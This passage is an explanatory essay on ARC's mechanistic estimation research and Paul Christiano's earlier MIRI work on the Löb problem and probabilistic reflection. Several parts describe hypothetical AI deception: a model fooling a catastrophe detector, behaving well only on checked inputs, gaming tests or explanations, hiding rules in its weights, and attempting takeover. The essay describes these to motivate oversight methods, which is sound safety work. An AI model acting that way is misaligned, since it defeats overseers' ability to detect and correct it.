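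*Competing with sampling* connects this goal to a simple scheme for preventing catastrophes. Developers build a detector, perhaps from several copies of GPT-5, that checks a model's outputs for anything catastrophic. They search for the kinds of input that set it off, and train the model to set it off less often. Both steps require an estimate of how often the detector goes off, and random sampling is very slow at producing one if catastrophes are rare. A clever model might also fool the detector, which ARC treats as a separate problem.

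ARC's example is a detector that goes off only when three conditions hold at once. Each holds for one input in a million, and the model's structure shows that they are independent. The chance of all three is therefore 1 in 10¹⁸, so sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to find one case. At a million runs a second, that is more than 30,000 years. Measuring each condition separately takes about a million runs, so all three take about three million runs, or three seconds at the same rate.

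The saving depends on the three conditions being independent. If the second and third always hold when the first does, the real chance is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. ARC therefore needs a full account of a network's structure. An algorithm would use this account to calculate the estimate. ARC doesn't expect people to be able to read the account, which could be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself.

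### What does "mechanistic" rule out?

ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it is derived from how the network works. The term has no formal definition, but Mike Winer, a researcher at ARC, gives the working rule that an estimator must never assume that behaviour it hasn't seen resembles behaviour it has. The rule applies to the whole network, every part of it, and anything that could be computed from it. If two neurons rise and fall together on 100 random inputs, the estimator can't assume that they will do so on the next one.

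Suppose a program takes 20 bits as input, and a crude argument suggests that its average output is 0. Someone runs it on 100 inputs, and it outputs 1 every time. Generalizing from this sample would put the average at about 1. A mechanistic estimator adjusts only for the 100 inputs tested, out of 1,048,576 possible inputs, so its estimate rises from 0 to about 0.0001. If the program always outputs 1, this estimate is terrible and will remain so until someone explains the program's behavior. The estimator is not allowed to generalize from samples because a deceptive model could behave well on every input that anyone checks.

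The rule allows random choices. Winer's example is the share of whole numbers, up to about a billion, that have an even number of prime factors. If 5,100 of 10,000 randomly chosen numbers do, the sampling estimate is 51%. A mechanistic estimator might start from the presumption that even and odd are equally common and that different numbers are unrelated. The 100 cases beyond the expected 5,000 then raise its estimate from 50% to only 50.00001%. This is a good estimate if the presumption is right, and it seems to be, since 499,735 of the first million numbers have an even number of prime factors. If the presumption overlooks a pattern, the estimator could be badly wrong, but ARC believes that someone could then describe the pattern and correct the estimator.

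### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture is that good enough advice always exists. To state it exactly, let *M* be a type of network, θ its weights, *c* a context and *x* an input. The context might be the position in which two chess programs start a game, and *x* the random choices they make as they play. The task is to estimate the average of *M*θ(*c*, *x*) over all *x*. The estimator G also receives some advice π about the network's structure and a tolerance ε. The matching sampling principle holds that for every *M* there is an estimator G such that, for all weights θ, there is advice π at most a constant factor longer than θ with which G meets three conditions for every ε:

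- It takes no more time, up to a constant factor, than running the network on 1/ε² inputs.
- E*c*[(G(θ, π, *c*, ε) − E*x*[*M*θ(*c*, *x*)])²] ≤ ε² E*c*[Var*x*[*M*θ(*c*, *x*)]].
- It is mechanistic.

The right-hand side of the second condition is the squared error of a sampling estimate from 1/ε² runs. If ε = 0.01, G gets about as much time as 10,000 runs take, and its estimate must be at least as accurate as the average of those runs.

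This is a worst-case principle because it covers all weights, including any that an enemy might choose. Only the context is random. An earlier version had no context, so the advice could state the answer. Now the same advice has to help with more questions about the network than it could list answers to.

One of ARC's examples shows why the conjecture might be true. By a simple argument, a circuit with 100 input bits should output 1 half the time, but it actually does so 49% of the time. Perhaps different parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs, in which case the advice can include that fact. Or perhaps only the first 10 bits matter, and by chance the circuit outputs 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The advice then only needs to identify those bits, and the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations. Random sampling would need about 10,000 runs to distinguish 49% from 50%. But with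 time for only 512 runs, the estimator would be just slightly more accurate than sampling, which is why the principle only requires the estimator to match it.

Advice is useful only if it can be found, so ARC has a second version of the principle, called "train and explain", in which an explaining algorithm runs alongside the network's training and produces the advice as it goes. It may take as long as the training itself, up to a constant factor. If it took exactly as long, it would double the computation needed for training, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe. In the builder-breaker game, ARC had looked for a safe method that needed only a little more computation.

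The average-case form of the principle is much more modest. It holds that for any type of network and any degree of precision, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that type. Random weights contain no learned structure, so the estimator needs no advice. Nearly all of ARC's finished results are average-case results.

### How cumulant propagation works

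The most developed estimator is for multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which every number in one layer feeds into every number in the next. It carries statistics of the inputs through the network without running the network on any particular input.

A tiny example shows the steps. The two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The first layer computes *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *x*₁ − *x*₂ and replaces any negative result with zero. The second layer subtracts the second result from the first and again replaces a negative result with zero. The task is to find the average output.

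1. The sum and the difference each have mean 0 and variance 2, and they are unrelated.
2. After the negative values become zero, each has mean 0.564 and variance 0.682.
3. Subtracting one from the other gives a quantity with mean 0 and variance 1.363.
4. If this quantity followed a bell curve, its average after the last step would be 0.466.

The true average is 0.399. The estimate is too high because the quantity in step 3, which, for one thing, is exactly zero a quarter of the time, doesn't follow a bell curve. Cumulants are statistics that describe such differences. The first is the mean, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones are all zero for a bell curve. Including the fourth cumulant lowers the estimate to 0.442, which is still too high.

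The method works much better on wide networks, because each number in a layer is a sum of hundreds of nearly unrelated terms, and such sums roughly follow a bell curve. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) showed in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that if a layer contains *n* numbers and the estimator tracks cumulants up to order *K*, the squared error shrinks like 1/*n*ᴷ. With *K* = 3, doubling the width cuts the squared error to an eighth. To achieve this, they had to refine the basic method ARC had described in 2022. A neuron's relation to itself doesn't weaken as the network gets wider, so the estimator has to calculate such terms more carefully. When the researchers left out these refinements, the error stopped shrinking.

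To reach a squared error of about ε², sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/ε², while the best version of cumulant propagation takes time proportional to *n*/ε², so cumulant propagation is faster by a factor of *n*, ignoring constants. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, a fairly small ε and neurons that apply a polynomial, though the researchers expect it to extend to other kinds of neurons.

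They also tested the method on networks 256 numbers wide that replace negative values with zero, as in the example. With two hidden layers, the best versions did about 1,000 times better than sampling for the same number of arithmetic operations, and with four layers about 10 to 100 times better. With eight layers, the method did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. Spreading the samples more evenly improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of 10 at most. In running time, though, cumulant propagation was often slower than sampling because ARC hadn't optimised the code.

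The results on rare events matter most for ARC's purpose. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of four-layer networks so that a neuron outputs 1 only if its value is above 3. With a budget equal to 5,695 sample runs, the estimator's typical error was under 30% for events with a chance of about one in 570,000. Sampling with the same budget would have a 99% chance of producing no such event. The estimator continued to beat every other method they tried until the events were nearly 100 times rarer.

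Training on these estimates is less advanced. The researchers trained a small network to imitate a random one twice as wide, using gradient descent on the estimated loss. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the estimates become less reliable as the small network stops being random.

That is also the main obstacle to using the method on real models. Training can make a few high-order relations between neurons very important, and an estimator that tracks only the low-order ones will miss them. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the plan to a proof by induction. Every network starts out random, so random networks are the base case. ARC does not yet have an algorithm for the inductive step, which would update the advice each time training changes the weights.

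### Random products and tiny trained networks

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* also tests the average-case principle on problems outside neural networks. Each answer is the average of a long product, and the estimator multiplies in one factor at a time. One of these problems is counting the ways to satisfy a random list of clauses such as "A or B or C", where each letter is true or false. Each clause rules out an eighth of the possibilities, so two clauses with no letters in common leave 49/64 of them. Shared letters can change that fraction. "A or B or C" and "A or D or E" together leave 50/64, but if the second clause is "not A or D or E", they leave 48/64. With hundreds of clauses there are too many such interactions to track, so after each clause the estimator simplifies its running description, keeping what is most likely to matter for the remaining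 clauses.

On most of these problems, ARC's methods roughly match or beat sampling, apart from logarithmic factors. They are further behind on the permanent of a random matrix of zeros and ones.

Trained networks, even very small ones, have been much harder to explain. AlgZoo is ARC's collection of tiny networks trained on simple tasks, including finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano wrote that explaining these models would be "a huge milestone for us". He didn't think other interpretability methods could explain any of them either, at least by ARC's standard, which requires an exhaustive explanation.

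A commenter replied that he had already done it. According to a summary he had Anthropic's Claude Fable write, his method calculated that one model with 432 weights was 95.3% accurate, which exactly matched the result from sampling. The model made mistakes only when two adjacent numbers in the ranking were almost equal. The code reportedly reproduces these results in minutes, but he keeps it private, so it is hard to tell whether the explanation would meet ARC's standard.

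### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026 ARC and AIcrowd, a platform for programming contests, opened a contest to improve ARC's estimates for random networks. Contestants write a program that takes in the weights of a random network and estimates the average output of each neuron in the last layer. AIcrowd ranks the programs by their accuracy within a fixed limit on arithmetic, with a bonus for using less. Contestants may use any method, but the organisers wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that they strongly expected the best possible method to avoid sampling entirely.

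The results so far depend on the shape of the network. The warm-up round used networks 256 wide with 8 layers, and the best programs appeared to combine a form of cumulant propagation with small trained networks. For Phase 1 the organisers raised the depth to 32 layers, and most of the best methods were variations on sampling. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* explains that the organisers made the Phase 2 networks 1,024 wide and 16 layers deep, partly to give methods like cumulant propagation a better chance.

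Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error of cumulant propagation depends on depth divided by width. This ratio was 1/8 in Phase 1 and 1/64 in Phase 2. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 96 layers and a width of 12,288, a ratio of 1/128. Depth may therefore not be the main obstacle for large models, although GPT-3 was a trained transformer, not a simple random perceptron.

A few contestants have described their own entries. In Phase 1, skye_nygaard (2026) reported a score 4.2 times better than the sampling reference on 50 public test networks. The error was only about 2.7 times lower, and the rest of the advantage came from the bonus for using 64% of the budget. In Phase 2, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) reported an improvement of about 25% on its baseline from combining three parts covariance propagation, which stops at second-order cumulants, with one part sampling. One would expect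 this improvement if sampling had three times the squared error of covariance propagation and their errors were unrelated.

Phase 2 closed on 17 October 2026. One contestant said the winners would be announced on 15 November, but AIcrowd doesn't seem to have published them by early December. The contest can show only what people found in a few months, not the best possible method. Nobody yet seems to have a mechanistic method that clearly beats sampling on deep, narrow networks, even when those networks have no learned structure to explain.

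### From worst cases to average ones

ARC still wants a method that works in the worst case, but its best results are about the average case. Wu and colleagues' guarantee averages the error over random weights, so the method could still fail badly on a small enough fraction of networks, and an adversary could choose one of those. The results on random products have the same limit. ARC has gone a little further with two-layer networks, where it wants an estimator that works for any second-layer weights while the first layer stays random. By late 2025 it had made substantial progress on this problem but had not solved it.

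The principle is still very demanding, since its main version covers every possible set of weights and "train and explain" covers every training algorithm, averaging only over the random choices made during training. Christiano wrote in the comments on his post that ARC would test a finished algorithm against familiar failure stories, such as a model that wants a low loss only because it is trying to take over. The breaker therefore still has a role, although most of ARC's daily work is now on problems with random instances.

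Winer describes ARC's hope as turning worst cases into average ones. A list of 1,000 coin tosses with 900 heads would be extremely unlikely for a fair coin but ordinary for one that lands heads 90% of the time. An estimator designed for fair coins would do badly on the list unless it was given the bias as input. Similarly, a trained network's weights would be extremely unusual if drawn at random, but they might be typical of some more structured distribution. If the advice described that distribution, ARC could use an average-case estimator for it.

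A good description must be short and quick to use, but these aims can conflict. AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, without any human games to copy. The rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine all its weights, so together they form a very short description, but recovering the weights from it takes as long as the original training. Winer suggests that the advice might consist of a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run. He calls many of these ideas half-baked, because ARC doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial example, and says that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

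Cryptography gives ARC a reason to look at more than the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This is a way to rewrite a program so that nobody can learn more from its code, in any reasonable time, than they could by running it. Suppose an accounting program has a hidden rule to send all the money to a thief when someone types a certain password. In the original code, an auditor can read the rule. After obfuscation, an auditor with every line of the program may do no better than someone guessing passwords. A network's weights could hide a rule in the same way, and a worst-case method has to allow for this even if ordinary training would never produce such weights.

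ARC proposes to watch the training and record each piece of structure as it appears. An observer who saw the thief's rule before the obfuscation could write it down, and the estimator could use the note later. Notes would also help with bad luck. If a developer tried a million random networks and kept the one with the strangest average output, nothing in the network's structure would explain that output, but an observer could record how the developer had chosen it. The estimator doesn't have to verify such notes, because the guarantee in "train and explain" covers the algorithm that writes them. Because ARC's method relies on these notes, it might not work on a finished model from a developer who kept no record of its training.

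The plan also has to deal with real data. Nobody can work out from a model's weights how often people ask for homework help. Winer thinks developers can safely learn this from samples, because nobody has optimised the world to fool them, whereas training optimises a model to look good to them. For example, if the inputs follow a bell curve with an unknown centre, developers can estimate the centre from data and then calculate the model's average output mechanistically. ARC has spent little time on more realistic cases.

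ARC has mostly put on hold mechanistic anomaly detection, which means checking whether a new case has the same explanation as trusted ones. Winer says nobody has managed to state it as an exact conjecture. He can't explain how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can, though many of his colleagues are still optimistic. For now, ARC is concentrating on why models get a low loss at all.

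### Christiano's return and his forecasts

When Christiano returned to ARC in August 2026, he estimated a 20–30% chance that existing methods for alignment and control will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. He means that people could no longer get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over. ARC is his backup plan for that case. He expects that even a successful effort to buy time would probably gain months or years, not decades, and that people would spend much of that time dealing with immediate threats, so he wants to do some of the thinking now.

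In *Returning to ARC*, he rests the plan on two bets. The first, which he thinks is very likely true, is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. The second, which he gives less than even odds, is that finding the explanation for what a network does is not much harder than training the network to do it. His main reason for hope is that mathematicians have found thousands of surprising phenomena by hand and reliably explained them by hand, so gradient descent might likewise find explanations for what it has found. But some of those explanations took generations, and ARC can't wait that long for one that covers trillions of weights.

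Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. To achieve them, ARC would have to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, extend the method to real-world data, and use it to answer questions that sampling can't. In 2021 he gave a 25–50% chance of reaching an easier goal, a strategy with no plausible story of how it would fail. Counting smaller benefits as well, he expects the next few years of ARC's work to reduce the risk of a takeover by a couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He considers this an exceptional return for such a small project.

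He thinks that if the plan fails, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months, between February and August 2027. ARC had no comparable timeline for discovering failure when it judged its ideas by whether anyone could think of a counterexample. In November, Christiano and Wiblin still described leading ARC as his main role.

### Can anyone read alignment from a computation?

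One commenter on the post doubted that the weights contain what ARC needs, even if ARC can explain them completely. Whether an action is aligned depends on what someone wanted, what they knew, who else it affects and how things turn out. An employee who follows an instruction exactly may be helpful, negligent or manipulative, depending on facts that are not in the instruction or in the employee's head. The commenter argued that there are endless ways to divide up the computation, and that a complete explanation would not show which one matters to people. He accepted that ARC's methods might help with narrower questions, such as whether a system opened files it had no permission to read.

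Christiano's answers to other commenters deal with part of this objection. In his chess example, someone would ask how likely the model is to win, and the estimate would be lower in games where it isn't trying. He doesn't expect the explanation to contain a statement such as "the model is not trying to play chess well". Developers could likewise ask how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated an incident. That probability should rise sharply when a model starts trying to take over. The investigators decide what counts as horribly wrong, and the explanation only has to predict what they would find.

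This doesn't work if the takeover is so well hidden that even an investigation would miss it. Developers might ask about a more thorough investigation, done after they had shut down every AI system at the most revealing moment. Christiano thinks an answer would give people most of what they want, but he calls it "far from bulletproof". ARC would eventually need a way to refer to the causes of what people observe, such as the diamond itself and not just the pictures of it, so the objection leads back to the problem of the vault. Christiano has some ideas about how to do this but not a complete account. Winer thinks the most neglected part of ARC's research is the question of what to align a model to.

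Another commenter asked why a model that games its tests would not also learn to game the explanation. Christiano replied that a mechanistic loss, unlike an ordinary one, could also depend on what the model would do outside training, so training could penalise that behaviour directly. This is a good reason to want such a loss, but it would work only if the estimator stayed accurate while training pushed the model towards the estimator's errors. ARC does not yet have such an estimator for trained networks.

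Other commenters asked whether the method would work for models that keep learning after release, or for many AI agents that interact over a long time. One also warned that a compressed explanation of how an AI system does something difficult could help people build more efficient systems that do the same thing.

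## What did Paul Christiano do at MIRI's early workshops?

At MIRI's first workshop, in November 2012, Christiano and three others worked on the Löb problem, which is that an AI that relies on mathematical proof seems able to approve only successors that trust less mathematics than it does. Christiano arrived with an idea about a related puzzle, the definition of truth, and the group spent the week trying to make the idea work.

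### Why a proof-based AI can't approve its equal

Suppose an AI runs a chemical plant and opens a valve only after proving, in a formal system T, that doing so is safe. It considers handing the plant over to a faster program that follows the same rule. The AI can easily prove that the new program will open a valve only if T proves it safe to do so. But the AI also needs to know that whatever T proves safe really is safe.

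Löb's theorem blocks this last step. T can prove "if T proves this statement, then it is true" only for statements that T can prove anyway. If T could prove it for "0 = 1", for example, T would also prove that 0 = 1. The AI could therefore approve only decisions it could prove safe itself, one at a time, which defeats the purpose of having a faster successor.

The AI can still trust a weaker system. Let T₁ be a system T₀ plus the assumption that everything T₀ proves is true. An AI that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses T₀. Repeating the construction ten times gives T₁₀. An AI that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, and so on, but the tenth successor uses T₀ and can't approve another in this way.

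### Probabilities in place of truth

"Everything T proves is true" is a statement about truth, and Tarski showed in the 1930s that no sufficiently expressive language can define truth for its own sentences. If one could, it would contain the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true", which is true if it is false and false if it is true.

The four participants wrote up their answer as *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, with Christiano as first author. The excerpt in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* describes two usual responses to the liar paradox. One is to discuss a language's truths only in a separate language. The other is to accept that some sentences are neither true nor false. The four found the second unsatisfying because the language then provides no way to test whether a sentence is undefined, and many useful statements about the language itself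 become undefined along with the paradoxes.

Christiano's idea was that a system might be able to describe its own probabilities even though it can't define its own truth. Let P(φ) be the probability the system assigns to a sentence φ, and let P('φ') be the expression its own sentences use for that probability. The reflection principle is that for all fractions *a* and *b*,

if *a* < P(φ) < *b*, then P(*a* < P('φ') < *b*) = 1.

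A system that assigns a sentence a probability of 70% is therefore certain that the probability it assigns is between 69.999% and 70.001%, but it doesn't have to be certain that the probability is exactly 70%.

In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky (2013) tested the principle on a sentence similar to the liar paradox: "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." If the system assigns it 20%, then by the principle it is certain that its probability is between 10% and 29%. It is therefore certain that the sentence is true and should assign it 100%. If the system instead assigns it 40%, it is certain that its probability is above 30%, so it is certain that the sentence is false and should assign it 0%.

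That leaves only 30%. The system is then certain that the probability it assigns to the sentence is extremely close to 30%, but it can be unsure on which side. It can give a 30% chance that this probability is slightly below 30% and a 70% chance that it isn't. Since the sentence is true only if its probability is below 30%, the system assigns it a probability of 30%, as required.

### What the fixed-point theorem supplies

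A similar argument has to work for every sentence at once, including sentences that refer to each other. The group used Kakutani's fixed-point theorem for this, and the single sentence above shows roughly how the theorem helps. Let *x* be the probability that the system now assigns to that sentence. The second column shows the probabilities it could assign once it knows *x* as precisely as the reflection principle requires.

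| Probability now | Probabilities it could then assign |
|---|---|
| *x* below 30% | 100% only |
| *x* exactly 30% | Anything from 0% to 100% |
| *x* above 30% | 0% only |

On a graph, this is a horizontal line at the top, a vertical drop at 30% and a horizontal line at the bottom. The graph has no gaps, so it must cross the diagonal, where the probability now and the probability afterwards are equal, and it does so at 30%. If the system had to know its probability exactly, then at 30% it would be certain that the sentence was false, and only 0% would be allowed. The vertical line would disappear, and the graph would jump over the diagonal. Kakutani's theorem guarantees a crossing under similar conditions for infinitely many sentences.

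The theorem shows that a suitable P exists but not how to find it. One reply to Yudkowsky's post explained that no program could compute P, because P must assign 100% to every statement provable in the underlying mathematics. No program can meet even the much weaker requirement of always giving an answer, with more than 50% for every provable statement of arithmetic and less than 50% for every refutable one. Suppose a program did, and take the statement "the program gives this statement less than 50%". If the program gives it less than 50%, the statement can be proved in arithmetic by following the program's steps, so the program should have given it more than 50%. If the program gives it 50% or more, the statement can be refuted in the same way, so the program should have given it less than 50%.

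### A week of failed versions

Christiano came to the workshop with the idea of using a fixed-point theorem to find consistent probabilities. By Yudkowsky's account, the four then spent a week proving that version after version couldn't work or wouldn't lead to an AI that could modify itself. A day after the workshop was supposed to end, they found a version that looked as if it might work.

Several readers wanted the principle to cover exact values, and the authors replied that they had tried "a fair bit" to replace < with ≤, without success. The most direct version fails on the 30% sentence, because *a* and *b* can then both be 30%. The system would have to be certain that the sentence's probability was exactly 30%, and therefore that the sentence was false.

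Yudkowsky thought that without a problem to solve, the group would have ended up with just more impossibility results. They kept going because it seemed that a rational agent reflecting on itself ought to be able to do this somehow. He told the story partly to interest mathematicians in Friendly AI, so he had a reason to stress how productive the problem had been, but he was open about how little the group had settled. The week closely resembles the game ARC later played, though it may or may not have been the model for it.

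### What readers found in the draft

MIRI published the draft in early 2013, and a reader soon noticed that its main theorem was trivial as stated. The theorem adds a symbol P to a language L to make a larger language L′. The reflection principle was supposed to hold for all the sentences of L′, but in the draft it covered only those of L, which can't mention P and so can't refer to their own probabilities. P could therefore give each of them 0% or 100%. An author confirmed that a prime mark was missing and that the proof established the stronger claim. That claim rules out a P with only these two values, because of sentences like "this sentence has a probability below 50%".

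Other objections were about how much the corrected theorem achieved. Abram Demski, who later won a prize in ARC's contest, worried that the principle goes in only one direction. It makes the system certain of true statements about its probabilities, but it seemed to allow certainty about false ones too. An author answered that a slightly weaker converse follows. If the system gives any chance to its probability being between *a* and *b*, end points included, then the probability does lie in that range. The system can therefore know its own probabilities to any precision, but not exactly. The author was happy to accept this, since programmers never rely on exact comparisons between decimal numbers.

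Stuart Armstrong's example, the sentence "this sentence has a probability below 100%", shows a drawback of this. If the system gave the sentence less than 100%, the principle would make the system certain that the sentence was true, so the probability would have to be 100%. The system therefore gives it 100%, which makes the sentence false. Christiano replied that P can be wrong about its own values by an infinitesimal amount, one smaller than any ordinary fraction. He added that the system is certain of each instance of the reflection principle but gives a probability of 0 to the claim that the principle always holds. That is awkward for the Löb problem, where an AI needs to trust a successor in general, not just case by case.

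The principle also does little to guarantee good decisions. One commenter imagined an agent that can take $5 or gamble on a sentence G, which is true only if its own probability is below 10%. The gamble pays $10 if G is false and nothing if G is true. By the same reasoning as before, G has a probability of 10%, so the gamble is worth $9 on average. Yet an agent can satisfy the principle and still take the $5. If the agent is almost certain that it won't gamble, the principle barely limits what it believes would happen if it did. It may believe that G would then be more than 50% likely, which would make the gamble worth less than $5.

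One reader asked why people had to solve the Löb problem in advance, since an AI that cared about its goals would refuse to modify itself until it had solved the problem. Another commenter answered that such an AI might refuse to do anything useful, so people would instead build a system that worked well in practice but that they understood less, much as evolution produced humans.

In March 2013 MIRI wrote that the results suggested a way around Löb's theorem, but that nobody had yet explored this approach. Yudkowsky still wanted a version of the theory that a program could compute, and a step-by-step account of an AI using it to modify itself.

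MIRI also hoped to apply the method to set theory. If every description defines a set, there is a set S of all sets that don't contain themselves, and S contains itself if and only if it doesn't. Using probabilities could avoid this contradiction by giving "S contains itself" a probability of 50%. Yudkowsky warned that this part was at an even earlier stage and might not work out.

### Christiano's later work with MIRI

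The second workshop, in April 2013, lasted three weeks, and MIRI planned its second part for the original four alone. According to MIRI's *Research Workshops*, the participants found an improved version of the reflection principle, improved Benja Fallenstein's approach to the Löb problem, and extended Patrick LaVictoire's work on programs that cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma after proving things about each other's code.

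Christiano attended five of the nine workshops in this series, the last of them in May 2014. The September 2013 workshop was about decision theory, and the December one, two months after his Harvard talk, returned to the Löb problem and probabilistic logic. He also did research on his own between workshops, and MIRI credits some of it as a basis for the seven short technical reports that followed the December meeting.

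In June 2014, while a MIRI research associate, Christiano published "Non-omniscience, probabilistic inference, and metamathematics" as sole author. The probability function P in the 2013 draft assigns probability 1 to every provable mathematical statement. Christiano now wanted an algorithm that could run in a reasonable time, so it could not do this for all of them.

According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2014), the difficulty was to relax the rules of logical consistency while still being able to draw useful conclusions and learn correctly from evidence. For example, a reasoner who can't compute a distant digit of π might give each of the ten possible digits a probability of 10%, which strict consistency doesn't allow. But if the rules are relaxed too far, the ten probabilities might not add up to 100%. Christiano also discussed how physical observations could be evidence about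 abstract mathematics, if a mathematical theory is a hidden structure that helps explain those observations. MIRI said he wanted to take this broader look before continuing with reflection and truth.

His next paper with MIRI researchers, *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015), returned to self-reference. It begins with the game of Matching Pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are programs that can read each other's code. If each tries to predict the other by running its code, both run forever. If both could predict correctly, the first would always match and the second would always differ, which is impossible.

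The paper describes an oracle that programs can ask whether a given program, which may itself use the oracle, has a greater than *p* chance of outputting 1. The oracle answers yes if the chance is greater than *p* and no if it is smaller, but it may answer at random if the chance is exactly *p*. A program could ask whether its own chance of outputting 1 is more than half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The oracle avoids the paradox by answering yes half the time. The 30% sentence has the same solution, which is to allow some freedom exactly at the boundary.

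In Matching Pennies, each player asks the oracle which choice is more likely to win. Suppose the second player chose heads more than half the time. The first player, following the oracle, would always choose heads, and the second would then always choose tails, which contradicts the assumption. Supposing that the second player favours tails leads to a similar contradiction. The only consistent result is that both players choose heads exactly half the time. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which neither player could do better by changing only their own.

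Fallenstein and colleagues proved that players of this kind always reach a Nash equilibrium, and that for each equilibrium there is an oracle that produces it. Game theory usually starts with a list of players, but here a player can treat an opponent as an ordinary part of the world. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2013 post had already sketched much of this argument using the reflection principle, which clearly links the paper to the first workshop.

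Later researchers brought the oracles closer to real computation. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) improves on a 2016 paper that Taylor and Fallenstein, but not Christiano, co-wrote. Its strategies are limit-computable, meaning a program can produce guesses that get closer and closer to the right answer, though there may be no way to tell how close any guess is. Some of these strategies approach a Nash equilibrium even if the players don't know at first which game they are playing.

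Christiano attended two more MIRI workshops after that paper. One, in August 2016, was about machine learning. The other, in November 2017, was meant to explore where MIRI's agenda overlapped with his own research, which by then was a separate programme.

### The reviews of 2016

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, asked four of its technical advisers and eight outside experts to review recent MIRI papers anonymously, to help it decide whether to fund MIRI. One paper, by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, dealt directly with the Löb problem. They had written software that lets HOL, a logic for computer-checked proofs, reason about a copy of itself. Stronger assumptions about the existence of very large sets allowed a program to approve a longer chain of successors, but the chain was always finite.

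In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer of this paper called the results an important milestone and estimated that about 20 people in the world could have started such a project immediately. The reviewer's main criticism was that Fallenstein and Kumar hadn't tried the method on a program that really updates itself.

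Both internal advisers doubted that the problem was important. One was sceptical that it was a real obstacle to safe AI and wrote, "I agree with Paul Christiano's take on this question", linking to his essay on stable self-improvement. The adviser didn't quote the essay but gave two reasons of their own. First, a system that reasons by probability could judge its own reliability from the kinds of evidence that people use about themselves, so it would probably never meet the problem. Second, judging by the recent history of AI, people were unlikely to understand practical systems well enough to prove strong claims about them. The adviser also wrote that anyone who thought the question was clearly settled had probably not engaged seriously with the argument for MIRI's position.

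The other adviser found the paper the most impressive of the MIRI work they knew, but still rated it less promising than usual as safety research. They expected AI systems to rely mostly on rules of thumb and to use logic only where it helped. They thought that even if someone built an AI that relied on proof, there would be easier solutions, such as giving it enough extra assumptions for a long but finite chain of successors.

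The reviews therefore show that, within four years, Christiano went from being one of the people working hardest on a way around the Löb problem to being a source for doubts about whether it mattered much. They don't show how much he agreed with each of the adviser's reasons.

Soares (2016) replied in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* and agreed with most of the first adviser's points. He too thought that good probabilistic reasoners would probably avoid the problem, since people manage to trust themselves most of the time. But he wanted to know how such reasoners would avoid it, and pointed to MIRI's forthcoming work on logical induction as progress on this question.

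He was less impressed by the point about rules of thumb. He argued that if they approximate a method of reasoning that doesn't work, they probably won't work well either. He also rejected the finite chain. MIRI was trying to design an aligned AI in theory, with as much computing power as it liked, and to notice what it still couldn't do. It had no plan to run proof-based agents and wasn't simply unwilling to pick a large number for them. He thought the real disagreement was about how hard it would be to align advanced AI without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and how far basic research could change which kind of AI came first.

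Another of the papers was about assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, the subject of Christiano's 2014 report. The outside reviewers were less enthusiastic about this one. One noted that the algorithm's running time grows doubly exponentially. An algorithm that takes 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps, for example, needs about 4 billion at *n* = 5 and more than 10³⁰⁰ at *n* = 10. An internal adviser objected that the paper's guarantees apply only eventually. A system could meet them and still be certain of something false when it has to act, as long as it would correct itself with more time. Soares replied that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms. The best existing theories of ideal reasoning weren't computable at all, so he considered even a doubly exponential algorithm progress.

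### The Löb problem since then

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) support the advisers on one point. They credit Armstrong with observing in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. But he hadn't shown that such agents would trust their successors, and their paper sketches some first results of this kind.

One is about an agent that chooses a plan for every situation at once. If only its outward behaviour affects how well it does, it has no reason to modify itself, because any plan that includes a modification has an alternative that produces the same behaviour without one. Demski and colleagues don't find this very satisfying, since an agent that has already decided everything never has to trust its later self.

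A more realistic agent makes one decision at a time, but it may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a button twice, and gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it chooses red. It would have been better off modifying itself to choose green both times. The second theorem rules out such cases by assuming that whenever a plan is at least as good as the agent's own, each step of that plan also looks at least as good to the agent. Demski and colleagues call this "a bold and unjustifiable assumption".

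## Which parts of ARC's work came from MIRI?

Christiano worked with MIRI for years before he founded ARC, but that doesn't show which parts of ARC's work came from MIRI. ARC's debt to MIRI is documented for the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, because Christiano or ARC acknowledged it in writing. It is likely for the mathematics of heuristic arguments, where other evidence points to it, and unsupported for the builder-breaker game, where there is only a resemblance.

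### The problem

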